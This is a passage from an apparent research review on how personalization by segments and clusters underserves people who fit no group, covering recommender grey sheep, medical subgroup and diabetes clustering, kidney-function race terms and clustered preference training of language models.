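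They also suggest that a large number of grey sheep can make recommendations worse for everyone else, because the average error on FilmTrust falls by 1.3 percent, to 1.46, when they leave the grey sheep out. But removing the 157 worst-served people lowers the average even if nothing changes for the others. The average of the two groups' errors, weighted by group size, is 1.48, the same as the figure for all users. The drop is therefore no evidence that anyone else's recommendations improved.

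The gap was much wider in the larger study by Gras and colleagues. They used the root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes. The median error was 1.18 for grey sheep, 51 percent higher than the 0.78 for normal users. At least three quarters of the grey sheep had a higher error than three quarters of the normal users. The median for all users was 0.80, so a builder who looked only at that figure would hardly notice the problem.

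Boualaoui and colleagues found that the error for grey sheep was 48 percent higher than for normal users on a later version of FilmTrust, but only 7 percent higher on MovieLens. The size of the loss depends on the data and on who counts as a grey sheep. Flagging only the most extreme users tends to produce a larger gap, so a builder should report the share of users flagged alongside the loss.

### Which music listeners lose out

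Recommenders tend to favour popular items, partly because they have more data on them, so people with less popular tastes often get worse recommendations. This effect is known as mainstream bias. *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation* (Kowald, Schedl and Lex, 2019) tested for it among 3,000 Last.fm users: the 1,000 with the least mainstream taste, 1,000 around the median and the 1,000 with the most mainstream. The systems predicted how often each person played an artist, on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

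The least mainstream listeners had the highest error under all four algorithms. With matrix factorization, their error was 38.5, compared with 37.3 for the most mainstream group and 30.6 for the middle group. The middle group probably did best because its members had listened to 715 artists on average, compared with about 500 in the other two groups, so the system had more data on them. If distance from popular taste were the main cause of error, the most mainstream listeners should have had the lowest error.

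*Support the underground* deals with this problem by comparing 2,074 beyond-mainstream users with 2,074 mainstream users who listened to similar amounts of music. It predicts how often they played individual tracks. Kowald and colleagues also clustered the less popular tracks by sound and assigned each beyond-mainstream user to the cluster they played most, adjusting for cluster size. One user had played nothing from any cluster and remained unassigned.

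| Listeners | Number | Error, matrix factorization | Error, nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 2,074 | 54.8 | 68.5 |
| Beyond-mainstream, all | 2,074 | 57.8 | 71.7 |
| Ambient | 143 | 54.2 | 69.8 |
| Electronica | 642 | 56.6 | 71.0 |
| Folk | 369 | 57.2 | 70.3 |
| Hard rock, punk and hip-hop | 919 | 59.7 | 73.2 |

The overall gap was about 5 percent, but it varied widely between groups. With matrix factorization, ambient listeners got slightly better recommendations than mainstream ones, though the difference was not statistically significant. Ambient listeners were the smallest of the four groups, and the largest group got the worst recommendations, so rarity alone does not reliably predict who will get worse recommendations.

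Kowald and colleagues attribute the pattern to openness, meaning how much people listen to other groups' music. Ambient listeners also played folk and electronica, which gave the system more users to compare them with. Listeners in the hard rock, punk and hip-hop group, which was served worst, mostly kept to their own group's music. But similarity within each group could also explain the pattern, because collaborative filtering depends on finding similar people. Ambient listeners had the most similar tastes within their group, while the worst-served group combined fans of hard rock with fans of hip-hop, who may have little in common. Four groups are too few to separate these explanations. If the second is right, the worst-served group did badly partly because it was a poor segment, and dividing it might help.

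### How poorly served users disappear from the data

A person who gets bad recommendations may stop using the service. The next version of the model then has less data on people like them and may serve those who remain even worse. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe this cycle with a simple rule:

users next round = current users × share who stay + new users

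In one simulation, retraining a model on the users who stayed eventually created misfits. Two groups of equal size began with equally accurate predictions. By chance, the model received slightly less data from one group, so it adjusted to suit the other. More of the group with less data then left, and the model fit that group even less well. In most runs, accuracy for the shrinking group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds.

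Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the idea on people. Participants copied out tweets in African-American or Standard American English using an autocomplete system, then rated the system and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used 1,000 responses to simulate repeated rounds of use. With ordinary training, about 70 percent of users assigned tweets in African-American English would stay each round. Concentrating training on the examples with the largest errors raised this to 85 percent but slightly reduced satisfaction among the other users.

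Small differences in retention can produce large differences in group size. If a group gains 1,000 new users each round and 70 percent of its members stay, its size settles at about 3,300. At 85 percent, it settles at about 6,700. These figures hold only if retention stays constant. The experiment also measured what people said they would do after one short task, not whether they left.

The alternative training method needs no group labels, which makes it attractive for grey sheep. However, large errors can also come from noise, so the method may give extra weight to inconsistent users. Its guarantee assumes that poorly served people belong to a group of some minimum size and weakens as that size shrinks, so it offers little to someone whose tastes nobody shares.

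Users who leave also distort the builder's measurements. Suppose 950 users have a loss of 2 each and 50 misfits have a loss of 20 each, for an average of 2.9. If half the misfits leave, the average falls to about 2.5, even though the system has not improved for anyone. A builder should therefore keep the last measured loss of everyone who leaves and report it alongside the average for current users.

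Treating groups equally at each step may not stop the decline. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) shows that a fairness rule can make the imbalance worse over time if it equalizes something other than what drives people away. If people leave because of errors, for instance, the builder has to compare error rates across groups, not just the number of recommendations each group is shown.

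### Whether separate models helped

Gras and colleagues tried putting all the grey sheep in a segment of their own by training a matrix factorization model on them alone. The model's median error for these users was 1.27, about 8 percent worse than the general model's 1.18. People who differ from the majority often differ from each other too, and the new model also had far less data. Keeping everyone in the training data but giving grey sheep more weight didn't help either.

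Gras and colleagues got better results by training a separate model for each of 300 grey sheep, using that person's ratings and those of the most similar normal users. With only 100 similar users, these models did worse than the general model. With about 250 they matched it, and with 1,500 the median error fell to 1.06, an improvement of about 9 percent. Error fell for 72 percent of the grey sheep, and 20 percent had a lower error than the typical normal user. Many grey sheep did have similar users whose ratings were useful, but the general model had diluted the influence of those ratings.

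Gras and colleagues also report that more than 82 percent of grey sheep can gain at least 10 percent, but this figure is probably too optimistic. Choosing the most similar users achieved such a gain for 54 percent. For the rest, they tried up to 500 random sets of normal users per person until one worked. With so many attempts, some will succeed by luck, and the experiment had no further ratings to confirm the gains. They found no pattern in the sets that worked, and they consider one model per person impractical for a large service.

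Another option is to stop relying on other people's ratings. Ghazanfar and Prugel-Bennett trained models on descriptions of the films each grey sheep had rated, including genre, director, actors and reviews. Compared with collaborative filtering, the best of these content-based models reduced error for grey sheep by 5.4 percent on MovieLens and 11.4 percent on FilmTrust. On MovieLens, the same approach made predictions worse for users overall, so a system would have to switch models only for the people it flagged. The MovieLens gain was again measured on 18 people, and a system that flagged users wrongly would move many ordinary users to a worse model.

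Giving some items and users more weight in a single model has had mixed results. Liu and colleagues gave more weight to unpopular items and very active users, which raised recall for niche users by 23 percent on average with basic matrix factorization. With LightGCN the gains were small, and recall for all users rose by only 1.2 percent. They also found that adding data from active niche users improved recommendations for the whole user base more than adding data from the same number of users in any other group, so a service that loses these users may give worse recommendations to those who stay.

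A simulation gives more encouraging results, but for people who are easier to help. *Decoupled Recommender Systems* (Buhayh, McKinnie and Burke, 2025) modelled 600 MovieLens users, 10 percent of whom liked Westerns. The simulation multiplied these fans' interest in Westerns by four and divided everyone else's by four. With one mainstream recommender, the fans were much less satisfied than other users. When users could switch to a second recommender that offered only Westerns, the fans' satisfaction rose sharply, while other users' satisfaction fell slightly, probably because some of them tried the new recommender and disliked it.

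These fans all wanted the same thing, so they were a segment the original system lacked rather than grey sheep in the usual sense. Before treating flagged users as individuals who fit nowhere, a builder should check whether some of them are similar enough to form their own segment.

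## Measuring the loss in medicine, where each patient belongs to many subgroups

A recommender system usually places each user in one segment, but a patient belongs to many groups. One patient may be old, female and diabetic, with weak kidneys and high blood pressure. Doctors often have evidence about how a treatment works in each of these groups, and the findings can conflict.

### Why subgroup results can mislead

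A randomized trial uses chance to decide which patients receive a treatment, then compares their outcomes with those of the other patients. Its main result is the average effect across all patients. A subgroup analysis repeats the comparison within one part of the trial, such as women or people with diabetes. According to *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* (2025), a literature review, most trial reports still analyze subgroups one trait at a time.

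*Using Group Data for Individual Patients* (Kent, van Klaveren and colleagues, 2020) explains that doctors predict a patient's outcome from the outcomes of a group of similar patients, called a reference class. The reference class problem is that each patient belongs to many such groups, which may give different predictions.

Suppose a trial of a drug against stroke has equal numbers of younger men, older men, younger women and older women. It reports that the drug prevents 2 strokes per 100 men, 4 per 100 women, 4 per 100 younger patients and 2 per 100 older patients. An older woman might expect a benefit somewhere between 2 and 4. But very different effects in the four combinations would produce the same report:

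| Patients | Strokes prevented per 100, one possibility | Strokes prevented per 100, another possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Younger men | 3 | −1 |
| Older men | 1 | 5 |
| Younger women | 5 | 9 |
| Older women | 3 | −1 |

In the last column, the drug causes one extra stroke per 100 older women, even though women and older people both benefit on average.

Chance makes subgroup results even less reliable. If a treatment works equally well for everyone and researchers make 20 independent subgroup comparisons at the usual 5 percent significance level, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will wrongly show a difference. Real differences are also easy to miss. If the treatment's effect differs between two halves of a trial by as much as its overall effect, researchers need about four times as many patients to detect that difference as to detect the overall effect.

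### Using several traits at once

The PATH (Predictive Approaches to Treatment Effect Heterogeneity) statement, a set of guidelines published in 2020, recommends using several traits together to predict how much each patient will benefit from a treatment. Heterogeneity here means that a treatment helps some people more than others. In one approach, risk modelling, researchers predict each patient's risk of a bad outcome without the treatment, then compare the treatment's benefit at different levels of risk. In the other, effect modelling, they build a model in which the treatment's effect depends on the patient's traits.

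Risk modelling can help in cases like this one. Suppose three unrelated risk factors each double a patient's risk of death, and each is present in half of all patients. A patient with none of them has a 2 percent risk. A drug cuts the risk by a quarter, but its side effects kill 1 patient in 100. Among all patients who lack any one of the factors, the average risk is 4.5 percent, so the drug prevents 1.1 deaths per 100 and causes 1. Among those who have that factor, it prevents 2.25 and causes 1. All six subgroups, defined by having or lacking each factor, seem to benefit. But among the eighth of patients with no risk factors, the drug prevents only 0.5 deaths per 100 and still causes 1.

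*Beyond One-Variable-at-a-Time Subgroup Analyses* (2025) uses risk modelling to divide the patients in a large stroke trial into four groups by predicted risk. It notes that risk factors often occur together in the same patients, which single-trait subgroups ignore. It lists as a weakness that its risk model came from the trial's own data, whereas under the PATH statement a good model developed elsewhere is preferable.

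Using more traits doesn't remove the reference class problem. Ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 combinations, so a trial of 4,000 patients would have about four in each. To make estimates for groups this small, a model relies on an assumption about how traits combine, often that their effects add up. In the stroke example, adding the effects gives older women a benefit of 3 per 100, which is right in the first column but badly wrong in the second.

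### Requiring every group to gain

Suriyakumar and colleagues show how this assumption can harm a group that gives its data to a system. They argue that personalization should never leave a group worse off, and they apply this condition to combinations such as young women as well as to women and young people separately. To test it, a builder trains a second model without the group traits and compares the two models' errors for each combination.

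Their invented example has 101 patients. The general model predicts that nobody has the condition. The personalized model also uses sex and age:

| Group | Patients | Have the condition | Errors, general model | Errors, personalized model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 24 | none | 0 | 24 |
| Young men | 25 | all | 25 | 0 |
| Older women | 25 | all | 25 | 0 |
| Older men | 27 | none | 0 | 0 |
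| Total | 101 | 50 | 50 | 24 |

Personalization halves the errors, but all the remaining ones fall on young women, for whom the general model made none. More data would not help, because the personalized model computes a score by adding three numbers:

score = starting value + amount for being young + amount for being female

The model predicts the condition if the score is above zero. Older men get neither addition, so the model is right about them only if the starting value is below zero. Young men and older women get one addition each, so the model is right about them only if each addition is large enough to lift the score above zero by itself. Young women get both additions, so their score would then be above zero too. The model therefore can't be right about all four groups, and training produces a model that is wrong about the smallest.

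A separate term for young women would solve the problem. Giving them the general model would also solve it, and would bring total errors to zero.

Suriyakumar and colleagues also tested six real clinical datasets. They report that with the most common type of model, which adds up the effects of group traits, at least one group had a significantly higher error rate in four of the six datasets. This is good evidence that the problem occurs in practice, but weaker evidence of how common it is. They tested 28 groups at a lenient 10 percent significance level, so without a correction for multiple tests, about three groups could show a significantly higher error rate by chance. The smallest dataset had 181 patients, and a fifth were set aside for testing, which left roughly nine test patients per group.

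Training a separate model for each group did not reliably solve the problem. On the sleep apnea data discussed earlier, it reduced the overall error on new patients by 7 percentage points but raised one group's error by 7.8 points.

Another of their tests shows that a group can gain from personalization and still get very poor predictions. The model predicted which of 2,066 critically ill patients with acute kidney injury would die. Adding sex and race lowered the error rate for Black women by 3.5 points, but the model was still wrong about 55.5 percent of them, which is worse than tossing a coin. A model trained only on Black women more than halved that error. The builder therefore also needs a stated standard of acceptable accuracy, as in the definition of fitting no segment. For Black men, adding race made the predictions worse, so they would have done better to withhold it if they had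 been given the option.

### The race term in kidney tests

A patient may also have no correct group to report. Until recently, a widely used kidney test classified every patient as either Black or not Black.

Laboratories usually estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that the kidneys remove from the blood. A high level can mean that the kidneys are weak or that the person has a lot of muscle. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* describes how the 2009 CKD-EPI equation, a standard formula for this estimate, came to include race. In the data used to develop it, Black people had 15.9 percent more creatinine than white people with similar measured kidney function. The investigators suggested that muscle mass explained the difference, and the equation raised every Black patient's estimate to compensate.

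For example, if the equation gave a non-Black patient an estimate of 55, it gave a Black patient with the same age, sex and creatinine level about 64. An estimate that stays below 60 usually means chronic kidney disease. The equation had no intermediate value, so a person with one Black and one white parent could appear to have the disease or not, depending on which box someone ticked.

In some countries, this affects most of the population. *Glomerular filtration rate estimated by the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI)*, a study of type 1 diabetes and genetic ancestry, points out that the correction has only two categories, African Americans and everyone else, while Brazilians have European, African and Indigenous ancestry. According to *Critical analysis of the estimated glomerular filtration rate* (2025), most Brazilians have both European and African ancestry,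 whatever race they report.

Adding categories did not solve the problem. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* describes an attempt to use four racial categories instead of two. The two versions still produced errors of nearly 15 units for Black people with good kidney function and 30 to 35 units for Japanese and South African groups.

The choice of category affected many diagnoses. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* calculates that deleting the race term would lower the average estimate of kidney function for Black American adults from 102.8 to 88.1 and classify about 981,000 more of them as having chronic kidney disease. Finding out how many of them really have it would require measuring their kidney function directly.

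In 2021, a US task force recommended a new equation for estimating kidney function, fitted without race. Nobody has to choose a racial category any more, but its result still doesn't show whether a particular person's creatinine is high because of weak kidneys or more muscle.

### Five clusters of diabetes

Researchers can also let an algorithm form the groups. In the best-known medical example, *Novel subgroups of adult-onset diabetes and their association with outcomes* (Ahlqvist, Storm and colleagues, 2018) clustered 8,980 adults newly diagnosed with diabetes in southern Sweden. It used six measurements: age at diagnosis, body mass index (BMI), average blood sugar over recent months (HbA1c), estimates of how much insulin the body makes and how strongly it resists insulin, and antibodies that indicate an immune attack on the pancreas. Patients with the antibodies formed one cluster, and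 k-means divided the others into four.

| Cluster | Typical patient | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Severe autoimmune | has the antibodies, makes little insulin | 6.4% |
| Severe insulin-deficient | similar, but without the antibodies | 17.5% |
| Severe insulin-resistant | high BMI, resists insulin | 15.3% |
| Mild obesity-related | high BMI, but little insulin resistance | 21.6% |
| Mild age-related | older at diagnosis, mild disease | 39.1% |

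Patients in the insulin-resistant cluster were more likely to develop kidney disease than those in the two mild clusters, although their doctors had prescribed similar treatment. Those in the insulin-deficient cluster had the highest risk of eye damage.

The clusters were also stable when Ahlqvist and colleagues resampled the data 2,000 times. However, before clustering, they had removed 42 patients with measurements more than five standard deviations from the average. This is common practice because a few extreme values can distort k-means, but it excludes some of the people most likely to fit no cluster.

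*Precision subclassification of type 2 diabetes* (2023), a systematic review, counts 22 studies that found the same four clusters among patients without the antibodies. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because, as *Type 2 diabetes subtypes for precision medicine* (Mori, Herder and colleagues, 2026) explains, many replications assigned new patients to the Swedish cluster centres or told the algorithm to find four clusters. The paper cites a count of 43 replication studies, of which only 18 let the data determine the number of clusters, and seven of those 18 found the original four. Four of the 18 lacked the estimates of insulin production and resistance, so they were not a fair test.

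Mori and colleagues also describe a simulation of patients with realistic correlations between their measurements but no subgroups. K-means still produced the four clusters. The correlations came from people who had cardiovascular disease and had had diabetes for almost nine years on average, so the result may not apply to newly diagnosed patients. But it shows that the clusters could recur across studies without being natural groups.

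### Patients between clusters

Mori and colleagues give the example of two 58-year-old women with identical measurements except for BMI, which is 30.0 for one and 30.5 for the other. The standard method puts the first in the age-related cluster and the second in the obesity-related cluster.

Such cases may be common. In *Recognising, quantifying and accounting for classification uncertainty in type 2 diabetes subtypes*, Mori, Zaharia and colleagues (2025) assigned 859 recently diagnosed Germans to the Swedish clusters. They used each person's distances from the four cluster centres to calculate the probability of belonging to each cluster, with shorter distances giving higher probabilities. The median probability for the assigned cluster was only 48.8 percent. One 40-year-old was assigned, with a probability of 34 percent, to the age-related cluster, whose typical member in Sweden was 67.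 The other three clusters had probabilities of 26, 24 and 16 percent, so the assignment was very uncertain.

*Four groups of type 2 diabetes* (Wesolowska-Andersen, Brorsson and colleagues, 2022) used 32 measurements to describe 726 patients as mixtures of four extreme profiles. In *Etiologies underlying subtypes of long-standing type 2 diabetes*, a study of 348 Emirati patients, four of the five clusters had a negative average silhouette, which suggests that many members were closer to another cluster than to their own.

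| Study | Who counts as having no clear cluster | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese patients, cited by Mori and colleagues (2025) | highest probability below 60%, from a machine-learning model | 14% |
| 348 Emirati patients | overlap with another cluster | 57% |
| Wesolowska-Andersen and colleagues | no profile contributes more than 60% | 65% |
| Mori and colleagues (2025) | highest probability below 60%, from distances | 72% |

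Differences in method explain part of this range. Suppose a patient is 1 unit from one cluster centre and 3 units from another. If the probability of belonging to each cluster is inversely proportional to distance, the patient gets 75 and 25 percent. If the clusters are modelled as two equal bell-shaped clouds with a spread of 1, the same patient gets 98 and 2 percent. The study by Wesolowska-Andersen and colleagues was also likely to find many mixed patients, because its profiles lie at the edges of the data, where there are few people. A builder can't use any figure in this range as the true share of patients who fit no cluster.

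These probabilities can be high even for a patient who is far from every cluster, as with the chatbot user at (3,9), so Mori and colleagues recommend also checking the patient's distance to the assigned cluster.

The clusters explained 17.4 percent of the variation in predicted heart risk when every patient counted equally, but 31.5 percent when patients with clearer assignments counted more. The second figure mostly measures how well the clusters work for patients who fit them well, because patients who fit badly barely count in the calculation.

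### Patients who change cluster

A patient may fit one cluster at diagnosis and another a few years later. Li, Donnelly and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectories of clinical characteristics, complications and treatment choices in data-driven subgroups*, followed 9,199 patients in the Netherlands and Scotland, sorting them into a slightly different set of five clusters. When they reassigned patients at intervals over eight years, between 59 and 72 percent were still in their original cluster.

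The insulin-deficient cluster was by far the least stable. In Scotland, only 8 percent of its members stayed in it for all eight years, compared with 77 percent for the insulin-resistant cluster. The insulin-deficient cluster is marked mainly by high blood sugar, which treatment lowers, so many patients probably left because their treatment worked. The insulin-resistant cluster may be less stable than it appears. One of its defining measurements, C-peptide, a marker of insulin production, was available only at the start, and Li and colleagues assumed that it stayed constant.

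Among Scottish patients who started in a mild cluster, those who moved to a severe one within two years went on to have heart attacks at 1.5 times the rate of those who stayed. The ratio in the Netherlands was 2.9. A hospital that assigned patients to clusters only at diagnosis would miss this increase in risk. Li and colleagues suggest repeating the assignment periodically.

### Clusters compared with individual measurements

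The alternative to clustering is to predict each outcome directly from a patient's measurements. Dennis, Shields and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Disease progression and treatment response in data-driven subgroups of type 2 diabetes* (2019), using two large drug trials. They built both kinds of model on the first trial, ADOPT, which had 4,351 newly diagnosed patients.

| Outcome | Variation explained by clusters | Variation explained by individual measurements |
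|---|---|---|
| Worsening of blood sugar over time | 8% | 9% (age at diagnosis alone) |
| Blood sugar on metformin | 15% | 35% |
| Blood sugar on a sulfonylurea | 20% | 33% |
| Blood sugar on a thiazolidinedione | 17% | 32% |

The last three rows cover the three drugs in the trial. The model based on individual measurements used only sex, age, BMI and starting blood sugar. Part of its advantage is expected, because people who start with high blood sugar tend to have higher blood sugar later, whatever drug they take. A model can predict later blood sugar well without showing which drug is best for a patient.

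Dennis and colleagues therefore tested the choice of drug directly in the second trial, RECORD, which had 4,447 patients. Because that trial assigned drugs at random, some patients happened to receive the drug that a given model would have chosen, or one it predicted to be nearly as good, while the others received a drug it predicted to be clearly worse. Over three years, the difference in blood sugar between these two sets of patients was 1.8 millimoles per mole when the model used clusters and 3.9 when it used individual measurements. The latter is about 0.36 percentage points on the older HbA1c scale.

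This is stronger evidence because the models were tested on new patients whose drugs had been assigned at random. Its main limitations are that both trials excluded people with kidney impairment, and neither included the newer diabetes drugs. The result is also an average, so it doesn't show how much patients between clusters gained.

A more recent model covers five classes of drugs, including newer ones, and uses nine routine measurements. Its developers trained it on more than 100,000 courses of treatment in British primary care. Mori and colleagues report that patients whose treatment matched its recommendations had blood sugar 5.0 to 5.3 units lower than other patients. In clinical trials, the advantage was only 1.9 to 2.4 units. The larger figure comes from ordinary medical records, where doctors' reasons for choosing a drug could affect the comparison. Dennis helped develop the model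 and co-wrote the review.

The model recommends the same drugs for the two women whose BMI differs by half a point. A small difference in a measurement changes its predictions only slightly, so no boundary separates the women.

### How far the defence of subgroups holds

Supporters argue that subgroups are simple, testable and practical for doctors. A single label can summarize a patient's risk of several complications, whereas the alternative may need a separate model for each. The 2023 systematic review found 12 studies that confirmed links between the clusters and patients' outcomes. *New approach to optimize therapy in type 2 diabetes mellitus* (2025) makes such links central to its case for classifying patients this way.

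The label is easy for a doctor to use, but assigning it correctly requires a fasting insulin or C-peptide test, which Mori and colleagues say is not part of routine care. The models based on individual measurements need only routine tests and can run on a website, so they may be more practical.

The most direct test of using subgroups to choose drugs did not support the practice. Mori and colleagues describe a trial that compared two newer types of drug in 126 insulin-deficient and 113 insulin-resistant patients. One type lowered blood sugar more in both subgroups, by 8.6 and 7.8 units, and the difference between the subgroups was not statistically significant. Starting blood sugar did predict who would benefit more. The trial doesn't settle the matter, because its strict entry rules made the two subgroups unusually similar. It also lasted only six months and measured blood sugar, while supporters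 mainly hope that matching drugs to subgroups will protect the heart and kidneys.

Clusters may also help researchers find causes. For example, unlike the other clusters, the insulin-resistant cluster lacks a genetic pattern linked to poor insulin production. Li and colleagues found that individual measurements generally predicted outcomes better than clusters did, but that adding the cluster label to those measurements improved some predictions, including those of weight and blood sugar. This is possibly because the label captures combinations of traits that a model misses when it only adds up their effects. A builder can therefore keep the clusters as one input without basing a patient's treatment on them alone.

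Subgroups work best when they reflect separate causes. Dennis and colleagues give the example of monogenic diabetes, a set of rare forms that each result from a change in a single gene. Genetic sequencing can reliably identify a patient's form, the forms don't overlap, and they need different treatments.

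## Measuring the loss in language models trained on group preferences

Chatbot developers learn much of what people want by showing them two answers to the same question and asking which is better. People often disagree, and training on everyone's choices together favours the majority. Some researchers therefore train on each group's choices separately. This often helps the typical member of a group, but few studies measure what it does to people who differ from their group.

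### How a model learns from comparisons

Nobody can judge every answer that a language model writes during training. Developers therefore first train a reward model, a program that predicts people's judgments by giving each answer a score. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

probability of choosing A over B = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

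In Gârbacea's example of the 60 percent who want direct answers and the 40 percent who want caveats, the formula matches people's choices if direct answers score 0.41 points higher. The gap would also be 0.41 if everyone were nearly indifferent and chose the direct answer 60 percent of the time, so the reward model's scores don't distinguish the two populations.

If 60 percent of people like only one style and the other 40 percent like only another, a system that must choose a style before it knows who is asking can satisfy at most 60 percent of them. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) proposes choosing after the system knows who is asking, which could satisfy everyone.

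### One reward model per cluster

Clustered training gives each group of users its own reward model. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) describes an algorithm for this that works like k-means, with reward models in place of centres. The algorithm assigns each user to the cluster whose reward model best explains that user's choices, then refits each reward model to the users in its cluster.

The algorithm also assigns users to a cluster when no cluster describes them. Suppose there are two clusters of equal size, A and B, and each cluster's reward model gives a probability of 0.8 to the answer it predicts. A user makes ten choices, of which A's model predicts four correctly and B's predicts three. The choices are four times as likely under A's model as under B's, so the user is assigned to A with a membership probability of 0.8. But the same choices are 37 times as likely under a coin toss as under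 A's model. A builder can identify such users by comparing how likely their choices are under their best cluster's model with how likely they are under a coin toss and under the general reward model.

Some of the theory assumes that every user fits a cohort. *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (2025) assumes that everyone in a cluster has exactly the same preferences, so a person with unique tastes would have to be the only member of their cluster. It acknowledges that real members differ slightly, but keeps the assumption for clarity and consistency with earlier work.

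### What Personalized GRPO changes

Clusters can also affect a later stage of training, when developers use the scores to adjust the language model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common method for this stage. The "group" in its name is a set of answers, not of people. The model writes several answers to one prompt, and GRPO gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (answer's score − average score of the set) / spread of the set

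Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, change what each answer is compared with. Their method, Personalized GRPO, keeps a running record of scores for each cluster of users:

advantage = (answer's score − average past score in the user's cluster) / spread of past scores in that cluster

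Suppose past answers for a hard-to-please cluster scored 0.3 on average, with a spread of 0.2. The model writes four new answers for a user in this cluster that score 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. Ordinary GRPO compares them with their own average of 0.5 and makes answers like the first less likely. Personalized GRPO compares them with 0.3, so the first answer gets an advantage of (0.4 − 0.3) / 0.2 = 0.5 and becomes more likely.

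Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary GRPO learns too little from users who are very easy or very hard to please. In their example, 90 percent of answers succeed in one cluster, 50 percent in another and 10 percent in the last. The average strength of ordinary GRPO's training signal is 0.6, 1.0 and 0.6 respectively, but the formula for Personalized GRPO gives the same numbers, so the example doesn't show an improvement. The methods differ when all the answers in a set get the same score. With a 10 percent success rate, all the answers in a set of four will fail 66 percent of the time. Ordinary GRPO gets no training signal from such a set, while Personalized GRPO makes all four answers slightly less likely.

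### Trials with different clusters and random labels

The main test used film histories from about 6,000 MovieLens users. Given a short description of a user and a list of recently watched films, a language model predicted which of several films the user watched next. Wang and colleagues formed the clusters with k-means, using only age, gender and occupation. They reported the gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-served clusters.

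| Training method | Accuracy | Gap between clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| Personalized GRPO, 1 cluster | 73.0% | 10.1 points |
| Personalized GRPO, 5 clusters | 75.2% | 8.5 points |
| Personalized GRPO, 10 clusters | 75.7% | 11.3 points |
| Personalized GRPO, 20 clusters | 75.7% | 6.9 points |
| Personalized GRPO, 25 clusters | 76.1% | 9.4 points |
| Personalized GRPO, 30 clusters | 74.7% | 16.9 points |
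| Personalized GRPO, 50 clusters | 74.1% | 26.9 points |
| 10 clusters, half the labels random | 74.3% | 12.0 points |
| 10 clusters, three quarters random | 73.9% | 18.7 points |
| 10 clusters, all labels random | 72.0% | 18.4 points |

Clusters based on real traits clearly did better than random ones. The differences between 5 and 25 clusters are probably too small to matter. Wang and colleagues point out that fully random labels should have the same effect as a single cluster, so the one-point difference in accuracy between them gives a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. The size of the overall gain is also uncertain. In another comparison, with four films to choose from, accuracy rose only from 63.8 to 65.8 percent.

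Wang and colleagues attribute the wide gap at 50 clusters to a lack of data in each one. Chance may also contribute if they measured the gap across those same 50 clusters. Suppose a model is right 75 percent of the time for everyone. Chance alone would produce an average gap of about 9 points with 10 clusters and 200 test questions in each, and about 31 points with 50 clusters and 40 questions in each.

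The random-label trials show how an average can hide harm. With three quarters of the labels random, overall accuracy was still 2 points higher than under ordinary GRPO, but the gap between clusters was 1.5 times as large. Variational Preference Learning, a rival method, showed the same pattern with correct data, with an accuracy of 75.3 percent but a gap of 23.2 points.

These trials don't show what happens to a person who receives the wrong label while using the system, because the label affects only how answers are scored during training. The finished model makes predictions from the user's own description and history, whatever cluster the user was in.

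### Why the gap can't reveal a user who fits no cluster

The gap compares cluster averages, so each user affects it only through their cluster's average. Suppose a cluster has 100 users, and the model is right 78 percent of the time for 95 of them but only 30 percent of the time for the other five. The cluster's average is 75.6 percent. If every other cluster also averages 75.6 percent, the gap is zero, even though the model is usually wrong for those five users.

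Wang and colleagues formed their clusters in a way that makes this problem worse. Two programmers of the same age and gender share a cluster even if they have no favourite films in common. In a separate test on book reviews, the clusters were star ratings, so a reader who gave one book five stars and another book one star belonged to two clusters. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that users at cluster boundaries may get worse personalization, but they didn't measure this in their experiments.

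### Giving a model the wrong community label

A wrong label matters more if the system uses it to write the answer. Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) tested this in *ComPO* with 187 communities on Reddit, where members vote on each other's comments. They assumed a community preferred a later comment to an earlier one if it got at least twice as many votes. They trained a small language model on more than a million such pairs, with the community's name before each question. They then generated answers with the right name and with a random one from the same broad topic, and asked GPT-4 which answer would get more votes in the community.

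| Topic | Right label beats no label | Right label beats random label |
|---|---|---|
| History | 62.3% | 56.2% |
| Politics | 59.7% | 58.8% |
| Finance | 56.7% | 52.2% |
| Science | 55.6% | 55.8% |
| Gender and sexuality | 55.0% | 54.0% |

The right label outperformed both a random label and no label in every topic. Kumar and colleagues conclude that answers meant for a different user make the current user's experience worse. That is true compared with the right label, but the table suggests that a wrong label may be no worse than none. In four of the five topics, the right label's advantage over a random label was smaller than its advantage over no label, and in science the two were almost equal. A misassigned user may therefore lose the benefit of personalization without getting worse answers than the general model would give.

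This evidence is indirect because it includes no direct comparison between random labels and no label. A random label could also name a very similar community, or even the right one. This would happen fairly often in finance, which had only 11 communities. A systematically wrong label, such as one that always confuses two opposed political groups, could do more harm than a random one.

Human judges also favored answers written with the right label, but less strongly. They preferred those answers 46.5 percent of the time and answers without a label 37.1 percent of the time; the rest were ties. Only some of the judges belonged to the communities, and they predicted what a community would like instead of giving their own preferences.

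Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their data treat each community as having a single taste, because Reddit publishes vote totals but not individual votes. The results therefore don't capture members who usually disagree with the majority. Adding the community label improved predictions only slightly. Reward models given the label picked the preferred comment 64.2 to 66.2 percent of the time, 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points more often than models without it.

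### Experts, novices and writers in two countries

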